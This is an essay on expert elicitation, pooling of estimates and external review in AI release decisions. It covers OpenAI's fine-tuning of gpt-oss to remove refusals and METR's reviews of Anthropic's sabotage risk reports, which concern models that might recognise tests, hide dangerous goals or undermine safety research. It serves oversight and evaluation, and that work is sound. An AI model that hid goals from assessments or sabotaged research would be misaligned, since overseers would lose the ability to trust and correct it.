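There is reasonable evidence that collecting estimates in a structured way helps. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, reports Rowe and Wright's conclusion that groups using Delphi can forecast more accurately than groups using unstructured methods. It also warns that real experts are hard to identify.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on 14 future measurements from the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish and the number of days of warm water. They assigned 76 people at random to eight groups, collected their estimates, and waited for the real figures. On an error scale where zero is perfect, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. After discussion the groups improved to 0.027,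 and six of the eight then did better than three-quarters of the individuals.

Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, which an organiser can do in minutes. The discussion added less, but it corrected some very large errors, usually caused by a participant misreading the question. It also improved the groups' 80 per cent ranges, which contained the true value 69 per cent of the time before the discussion and 77 per cent after it.

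Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted participants' accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Men's ranges contained the truth 61 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for women's. An organiser who invites only the most eminent people in a field may therefore lose some diversity without gaining accuracy.

These results apply better to some questions in a release review than to others. The reef researchers had years of monitoring data to reason from and learned the answers within months. A reviewer estimating how many graduates could break into a clinic is in a somewhat similar position, because someone could run a version of that trial, but a reviewer estimating the probability of a pandemic is not. Elicitation still prevents the eminent virologist from setting everyone's answer to the pandemic question,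 though nobody has shown that the resulting estimate will be accurate.

### Letting discussion shape the analysis

IDEA starts from a question that somebody has already chosen. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council argued that choosing the question is part of assessing the risk. Government agencies at the time often treated a description of risk as a summary that analysts wrote for decision-makers after finishing their work. The committee thought this produced technically sound answers to questions that the people affected were not asking.

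It recommended an analytic-deliberative process. Analysis means systematic work that other specialists can check, such as measurement, modelling or expert elicitation. Deliberation means that officials, specialists and affected people discuss the problem and try to persuade each other. The participants alternate between the two. They first discuss which questions to analyse, then discuss the results, which may lead to more analysis.

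Suppose analysts estimate how many extra clinics a year will suffer a break-in if the developer releases a model. A clinic manager replies that break-ins vary enormously. Her staff can work on paper for a day, but after a week patients start missing treatment. The analysts then run a second elicitation on how long the outages would last. According to these estimates, most of the harm would come from a few long outages in clinics without usable backups. The group can now discuss whether to help those clinics before the release, which nobody had considered when they were estimating only the number of break-ins.

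The committee judged such a process by whether its science was sound and addressed the right questions, whether the right people took part and could do so properly, and whether the final summary was balanced and informative. It did not expect deliberation to end every dispute. Deliberation also takes time, and a company with paid specialists can attend more meetings and argue more fluently than a clinic manager, so the facilitator has to make sure that the manager's question is analysed too.

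### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The largest elicitation on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. It then asked how their answers would change if language models acquired certain capabilities, or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The institute's online account, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, mentions thirteen capability scenarios and reports that 59 per cent of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

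The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. With several of the hypothetical capabilities, the figure rose to 1.5 per cent. One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The experts estimated the risk in a world where models have reached that level, and such a world probably differs from the baseline in other ways too. For instance, several companies might have equally capable models. The difference of 1.2 percentage points therefore doesn't isolate the marginal risk of a release. To estimate the effect of one release, a reviewer has to ask the experts for the risk with and without it, and tell them to hold everything else constant.

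Tying an estimate to a test result does let people see when the condition has been met. The experts gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, and in April 2025 SecureBio and its collaborators reported that the best available model outscored most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test of this kind. That result gave anyone who had accepted the experts' reasoning grounds to move from the lower figure towards the higher one without another survey.

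For a second estimate, one person built a model and then asked others to check it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a world in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion. These figures imply about two million deaths in an average epidemic and a value of $12 million for each life. A reader who accepts the probabilities could still dispute the $12 million, which is a value judgement.

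Six specialists and five generalist forecasters reviewed the work, and the two groups' median estimates were similar. But each reviewer was very uncertain about her own estimate, and the published chart hides some of the disagreement between them. It plots the medians of the reviewers' low, central and high estimates. This shows how uncertain a typical reviewer was, but it would barely change if one reviewer thought the danger a hundred times greater. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures have the same limitation, since a median of 1.5 per cent could be the same whether the highest answer was 3 per cent or 50 per cent.

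### What the spread shows about cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly where experts disagree. Murray and Quarks work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. The paper presents nine models of different cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success, and the damage from a success.

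The human experts worked on only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The researchers described specific hacking tasks from two benchmarks and, for each task, asked the experts to estimate the factors if attackers had an AI that could solve it. There were ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to produce about 50 sets of estimates, then attend an online workshop and revise them. This workload may explain why so few accepted.

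The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. Disagreement about the quantities also grew with the difficulty of the task the AI could solve. Part of the contrast may arise only because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, another hacking benchmark would do little to settle how many criminals would take up ransomware or how much they would cost their victims. Police records and insurance claims might help more.

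The spread also shows how well people know the limits of their knowledge. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should generally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were as confident in their unusual views as in their ordinary ones. This doesn't prove them wrong, because the whole group could be far from the truth, but a facilitator should ask them what they know that the others don't.

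Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure one third of the baseline, although the question was how much AI would add to it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. If experts write down their reasons, a facilitator can catch such errors before averaging the estimates.

For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts. They first compared its estimates with the human experts' estimates for the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the real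 ones did, perhaps only because the same language model generated all five sets of answers. They sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, even though the researchers had specified in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on the same idea, cites an earlier comparison in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. For a release review, a simulated panel is useful for testing whether the questions are clear, but the narrow spread of its estimates shouldn't count as consensus. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

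### Three ways to combine the same estimates

Suppose three reviewers have discussed the probability that a release will lead to a serious attack within a year, and their estimates are still 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent and 20 per cent. The organiser could combine these estimates in any of three common ways.

The median is the middle estimate, 1 per cent.

The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by three: (0.1 + 1 + 20) / 3 ≈ 7.0 per cent.

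Taking the geometric mean of odds requires first converting each probability to odds. A probability of 0.1 per cent means odds of 999 to 1 against an attack, 1 per cent means 99 to 1, and 20 per cent means 4 to 1. The product 999 × 99 × 4 is 395,604, and its cube root is about 73.4. Odds of 73.4 to 1 against correspond to a probability of 1 / 74.4, or about 1.3 per cent.

The same three estimates therefore combine to about one attack every 100, 74 or 14 years, depending on the formula. The next table shows how each result changes if one reviewer revises her estimate.

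| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | Lowest estimate falls to 0.0001% | Highest estimate falls to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.14% | 0.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |

A reviewer with an interest in the outcome can't move the median far by exaggerating, which is a major advantage in a multi-stakeholder review. With the geometric mean, a developer's ally could cut the result almost tenfold by answering one in a million, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero. With the arithmetic mean, an opponent of the release could double the result by saying 41 per cent instead of 20. The median resists such exaggeration because it ignores how extreme the other estimates are, but the reviewer who said 20 per cent may be the only one who knows about a working jailbreak.

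The arithmetic mean makes sense if one reviewer is right and the organiser can't tell which. The reviewers might have incompatible theories, for example that the safeguards will hold for years or that someone will break them within a week. If each of the three is equally likely to be right, the probability of an attack is their mean, 7.0 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts say 1 and 10 per cent and the reader has no idea which to trust. Murray and colleagues in effect used the arithmetic mean as well, because each run of their simulation took all its numbers from one expert chosen at random. In their ransomware model, a few very high outcomes pulled the mean above the middle half of the results.

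The geometric mean of odds suits reviewers who share a theory but make rough errors in both directions, where one guesses ten times too high and another ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether the organiser combines the estimates before or after the reviewers update on new evidence. If a trial result leads every reviewer to multiply her odds by four, the geometric mean gives 5.2 per cent either way. The arithmetic mean gives 23 per cent if the organiser combines the estimates first and 18 per cent if the reviewers update first.

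*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 rules on forecasts of world events and of whether scientific findings would replicate. Accuracy differed little between the rules, so track records don't settle the choice. A rule that moves the mean closer to 0 or 100 per cent did best, while the plain mean and the median were usually among the worst. The median's poor performance gives some support to the idea that outliers carry useful information.

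However, between 19 and 52 per cent of the events in those datasets happened, so the study is little help with rare ones. With the setting the researchers used for the replication forecasts, the winning rule would turn the 7.0 per cent above into about 0.001 per cent. That is lower than any of the three reviewers' estimates and would be hard to defend to the one who said 20 per cent.

The organiser should choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing any of them, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the answer they want. The decision-maker should also get the individual estimates and the reasons for them. If different rules give results as far apart as 1 and 7 per cent, the most useful next step is to find out why one reviewer is so much more worried than the others. Deciding whether either figure is low enough to release the model is a separate step.

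### Voting on the bird flu papers

Many panels vote instead of estimating. The best-known example in biosecurity is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's review of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. *Science* and *Nature* were considering the papers, and the US government asked the board whether publishing them was too dangerous.

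In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012 it considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. Both papers appeared within three months.

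By the second vote, the revised papers were clearer about the danger, and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Officials had failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them, so the compromise from December was no longer a real option. A member could therefore have changed his vote without changing his view of how dangerous the virus was.

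The tally of 12 to 6 doesn't show whether the six thought the risk was higher than the others did, thought the benefits were smaller, or wanted a wider safety margin. It also gives the same weight to a member who barely made up his mind and to one who feared a pandemic. If the three reviewers in the pooling example each opposed any release with a risk above 5 per cent, they would vote 2 to 1 in favour, and would still do so if the dissenter's estimate were 6 per cent instead of 20.

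The choice of speakers can also affect a vote. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to officials afterwards that the agenda for the March meeting had favoured publication. A panel that must decide yes or no can still vote, but its members should first write down their estimates and reasons in private. A later reader can then tell whether a reversal came from new facts, different options or a change in how much risk the members would accept.

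### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was one of its capability thresholds. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

Anthropic reported in its February 2026 Risk Report that none of the 16 participants believed better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Staff said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks and to weigh the organisation's priorities. Their estimates of the gain in their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. Anthropic called its case more tenuous than for any previous model and placed the model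 in a "gray zone".

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR examined the argument and found several faults in the survey. METR had access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material.

The answer options were too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. METR considered this a significant problem because the survey was supposed to support the claim that the risk was very low.

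The survey's wording may have encouraged staff to give reassuring answers. Its introduction described it as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the higher safety level. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording and the small number of participants as minor issues.

Five of the sixteen had at first chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with these five, whose answers implied more risk, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction,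 nobody would have found out. In an IDEA exercise, everyone would have seen the reasons on both sides and then answered again in private.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else, but still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up, and one did not answer.

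METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well, however careful the wording of the questions. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

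METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR became available only after the release, so a reviewer deciding before it could not have used that evidence.

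A survey's weaknesses matter even when its conclusion is correct, because the company may use the same method on the next model, which could be much closer to the threshold. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option for a chance below 1 per cent or the freedom to enter any percentage. It also wanted the company to describe how much experience each participant had with the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR expected the company to correct its account of the missing response.

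METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong threshold. A model could speed up AI research dangerously long before it could replace a researcher completely, while people still chose the direction of the work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the February survey, with a weaker model, the median employee had already reported being twice as productive. Both could be true, since faster coding may leave researchers waiting for experiments to finish. But a reviewer who took the employees' figure as the speed of research would have overestimated it.

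## Answering objections and recording dissent

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the staff survey, but developers do not have to make such corrections. A developer can thank its reviewers, make the easy changes and publish the same conclusion without outsiders learning which objections it ignored.

At a minimum, the developer should reply to each of the reviewers' points, give a reason for refusing any of them, and publish a record of the remaining disagreements. Scientists already do the first two when referees review their papers for a journal. The developer doesn't have to do everything the reviewers ask, since they may be wrong or may want something that would take a year. But giving a reason for refusing lets other people check whether the reason is good.

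### The question behind the gpt-oss review

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. An attacker could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or make it better at something dangerous, so testing only the released version would have missed much of the risk. OpenAI therefore asked whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the larger model until it reached High capability in biology or hacking. A model with High capability in biology gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

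OpenAI's researchers tested this by acting as the attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained one version to search the web and answer specialist biology questions, and another to solve hacking puzzles. On nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, these versions scored lower than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below High.

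OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available at the time of its tests. Two more open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss itself and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on OpenAI's later comparison, not on SecureBio's.

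### What the reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They could therefore criticise the method before anyone knew the results for gpt-oss, which made it harder to shape the criticism to suit those results.

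OpenAI limited what reviewers could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve how OpenAI drew out dangerous capabilities or add tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the new weights for others to develop further.

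A time limit is sensible when a developer wants advice it can use before a release. But this one excluded objections that would take too long to address, and some of the most serious problems take the longest to fix. Suppose a reviewer thinks that no written test can show whether an amateur would succeed in a laboratory. The remedy is a trial with real novices, which would take months, so she can't recommend it under these rules. Developers can set a deadline for changes, but they should still let reviewers record objections that would take longer to address.

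### Counting the recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six of them as urgent. After reading the published paper, it judged how many OpenAI had implemented.

| Subject of the recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's capabilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
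| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

By METR's reading of the model card, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. The two organisations disagreed about an urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and the reasons for those criteria. OpenAI lists this request among the recommendations it implemented and says it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR found no clear criteria in the published documents and classed the request as partly addressed.

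The difference between nine and eight matters because the disputed request was about how OpenAI reached its verdict. Reporting a total gives that request the same weight as a request for an extra chart. It also lets the developer decide when a critic has been satisfied, although the critic should decide that.

OpenAI reports that it received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made five, so at least seven of the urgent ones must have come from METR, but METR counts only six. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that overlapped. It could have prevented this uncertainty by publishing a numbered list showing which reviewers made each recommendation.

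OpenAI gave METR reasons for each recommendation it turned down. It published its reasons for refusing the three urgent ones in the model card, but has not publicly explained the other eight refusals.

The three published reasons are short, but readers can evaluate them. One recommendation was to let the model make several attempts in every test and use the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in some tests and expected little from repeating the rest. The paper's evidence partly supports this, since Wallace and colleagues tried several such methods in the hacking tests and none improved the score by more than four percentage points. Another recommendation was to measure how far open models could fill the gap when closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI said that closed models seldom refused its test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the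 comparison would reveal little about real malicious requests. The third rejected recommendation concerned a biology test called ProtocolQA.

### The dispute over ProtocolQA

A laboratory protocol is a written procedure for an experiment. Each ProtocolQA question contains a common published protocol with a serious error in it, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. For instance, the protocol might omit a washing step, leaving the sample contaminated. OpenAI turned 108 of the original multiple-choice questions into harder ones that require short written answers.

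OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42 per cent, and the expert baseline was 54 per cent. The model card calls the baseline the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. All the models scored below 42 per cent, so the discrepancy didn't affect the result, but it matters to anyone asking why 54 per cent is the right standard.

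One of the urgent recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it only imperfectly covers the troubleshooting people do in a real laboratory. Others were to strengthen the test. METR thought it was especially important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

Dropping the test could therefore have made o3 look more dangerous. If a model must beat the experts on every test to count as High, dropping ProtocolQA would move o3 from below High to High. If it only has to beat them on most tests, o3 is High with or without ProtocolQA. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so it can't have been applying the second rule mechanically. Because it had not published the rule it did apply, an outsider couldn't work out how much the rating depended on keeping the test.

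OpenAI kept the test, conceding that it had limitations but saying that it measured something the others didn't and that removing it would leave a major gap. This is a reasonable defence, since a novice whose experiment fails has to work out why. OpenAI added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. That explains why it made no change in August 2025, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A good reply would have said when OpenAI would consider those changes. A company that wants to release a model also has an interest in keeping the one test its models fail. OpenAI may not have kept the test for that reason, but this interest makes a full explanation more important.

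OpenAI did a good deal to make the test harder to dismiss:

- It replaced an earlier version that had overestimated models' performance, and retested every model.
- It checked that gpt-oss never refused a question, so a low score couldn't be the result of refusals.
- It blocked websites that might contain the answers, and ran o3 again under the same conditions.
- It used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.
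- It created a second test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online.

Twelve experts took the new test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4 per cent. No model reached it. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also remained below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, even though its training included the same kind of task. These results are much stronger evidence than the original test alone. They also partly answer the reviewer who wanted ProtocolQA dropped, because a second test with different questions gave a similar result.

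Both tests still consist of written questions. In an online discussion of the results, a commenter with lab experience pointed out that much laboratory work depends on physical skill, such as holding a pipette so that it doesn't contaminate a sample. He concluded that nobody really knows how much biological risk these models pose. OpenAI can't answer that objection by improving ProtocolQA, because written questions don't test physical skill.

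### The judgement that stayed out of reach

When METR asked for the criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that takes into account test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it had set them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

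The reviewers could therefore check whether the tests were sound, but not whether the results justified the verdict. Wallace and colleagues didn't settle this either, because they say that their paper does not aim to make the final determination. The Safety Advisory Group decided that the scores meant "below High", and no outsider reviewed that decision.

Thresholds that a company keeps private can stop its staff from moving the standard after a disappointing result, but outsiders have to trust that the standard didn't move. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them.

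Confidentiality also affected METR's account of this dispute. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response on the criteria originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because it considers its drafts confidential. METR did so, disclosed the removal, and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that METR saw relevant differences, but not what they were.

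Ryan Greenblatt, in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, pointed out another gap in the published record, which didn't show what outside experts thought of OpenAI's overall interpretation of the results. He praised OpenAI for consulting the experts, thought it had chosen them fairly, and guessed that they were mostly happy with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had made its changes. OpenAI had reported which of their suggestions it adopted, but an expert could see every suggestion adopted and still think the conclusion was wrong.

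Greenblatt's view shows how much a list of adopted recommendations leaves out. He was fairly happy with the tests but did not think they ruled out High capability, and he thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High. He guessed that the release might lead to around 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, but he tentatively supported it because he expected it to save more lives in the long run. OpenAI could have asked each reviewer whether they agreed that the fine-tuned model was below High, and how confident they were. Reviewers who thought this was outside their brief could have said so.

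### How METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic gave METR a written argument to assess instead of a set of tests to improve. Its sabotage risk reports address whether a model might, on its own initiative, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or tampering with the training data of future models. The first report, a pilot, concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4.

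METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses each claim in the argument separately. METR rated whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. This let METR agree with a claim and still say that Anthropic had argued for it badly. METR also classified its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant objection casts real doubt on a claim but does not change the report's main conclusion, while a critical one probably would.

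METR used almost the same format in early 2026 to review Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the report twice, before and after Anthropic revised it.

| | Opus 4, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, first version | Opus 4.6, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conclusion (the risk is very low) | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Key supporting claims | Agree with one, mostly agree with two | Agree with two, mostly agree with one, uncertain about one | Agree with three, uncertain about one |
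| Critical objections | None | None | None |

In the pilot, METR mainly disputed how much Anthropic could infer from its alignment assessment, the tests it uses to look for dangerous goals. METR thought Opus 4 might recognise that it was being tested, and believed Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

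METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts and questions for about two months. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and six significant objections, and the final version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the final objections were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

METR also showed why a reviewer shouldn't stop at the first reply. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's written reasoning. Reviewers use this reasoning as evidence of what a model is doing, but it is less reliable if training has pressured the model to write what its developer wants to see. Anthropic at first described the pressure as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted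 the first answer, both documents would have contained the same mistake.

For Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the main conclusion but raised two major objections. METR still worried that the model could recognise tests, and it noted some less serious misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities, because the company relied largely on the survey of 16 employees. METR said it would have been less confident in the main conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

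METR received the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic its draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drops two significant and six minor objections. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in one stage of training, although they could also arise in others. METR withdrew this objection after the revision and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim it concerned. But it remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

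METR published both reviews and recommends that readers use the first, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it (METR, 2026). Publishing both shows readers what Anthropic fixed and keeps them from thinking its original argument was stronger than it was. METR again published an original and an updated version when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in May (METR, 2026).

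METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic answered some of them with unpublished information, so the public can't examine why some objections were resolved. When an answer satisfied METR, METR usually left the objection in its first review and marked it as resolved by private correspondence. In one case, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on a worrying ability had problems with its method, and that the model was probably less capable than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

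METR also read the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. It thought that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk, though part of one passage could have stayed in. METR's review assures readers that Anthropic wasn't using the cuts to hide the weak parts of its argument, but they still can't check the missing evidence.

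### How Anthropic published the disagreement

Anthropic released the pilot report with two reviews, one by METR and one by an internal team that had not written the report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they largely agree with the reviews but do not endorse every concern in them. They think more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they didn't want to delay the report until everyone agreed on difficult questions.

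This is a good way to handle a dispute that nobody can settle quickly. Readers can compare the argument with the criticism, and METR did not have to soften its objections to reach a joint statement. But a general remark that the team doesn't accept every concern doesn't help much, because readers need to know which concerns the team rejects and why.

The pilot was also an easy case. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, and customers were already using the model, so waiting for agreement would have delayed only the report. A developer will find it harder to publish a reviewer's objections when those objections could stop a release worth billions of dollars.

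Anthropic also kept control over what METR could publish. It made no changes to the pilot review. For the Opus 4.6 reviews it had a general right of veto, which would have let it block publication of METR's dissent. It didn't use the veto, but METR reworded one minor objection that would have revealed too much about the model's training. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only.

Anthropic and OpenAI should each copy part of the other's process. Anthropic's format requires the reviewer to take a position on the main conclusion, which OpenAI's did not. OpenAI got its advice before the release, when it could still run new tests, while METR's reviews of Anthropic came after customers had the models. But METR could check OpenAI's changes only against the published paper, after the weights were out. For an open-weight model, reviewers should see the developer's replies and say whether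 they are satisfied while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

### A template for the dissent record

A dissent record needs only five fields for each dispute. Three of the disputes above might look like this:

| Claim | Objection | Evidence that would settle it | Developer's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High in biology | OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High | The criteria, with proof that OpenAI fixed them before the tests | The decision is holistic, and internal thresholds exist | Partly addressed |
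| ProtocolQA belongs in the biology thresholds | It covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly | A trial of whether scores predict people's success in a laboratory | It measures something the other tests don't | Refused, with reasons |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment | The model may recognise the tests | Measurements of how often it does so, and whether it then behaves differently | Anthropic generates new test scenarios for each run | Open |

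The laboratory trial in the second row is only a suggestion. The people who made the objection might prefer something else, which is a reason to ask them while the review is still going on.

The middle column is the most useful to whoever has to decide. If both sides agree that a certain measurement would settle the matter, the developer can make it or explain why it won't. If neither side can name such evidence, they probably disagree about how much doubt or risk is acceptable, and more testing is unlikely to help. They should then write "none" in the column so that nobody spends time on experiments that can't change anyone's mind.

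A few rules would prevent most of the problems in these two cases:

1. The first entry is the main safety claim behind the release. Every reviewer states whether she agrees with it, or says that she wasn't asked to judge it.
2. The reviewer writes the objection and decides its status. The developer writes the reply.
3. Each entry has a number, a date and the reviewer's name, unless she has a good reason to stay anonymous.
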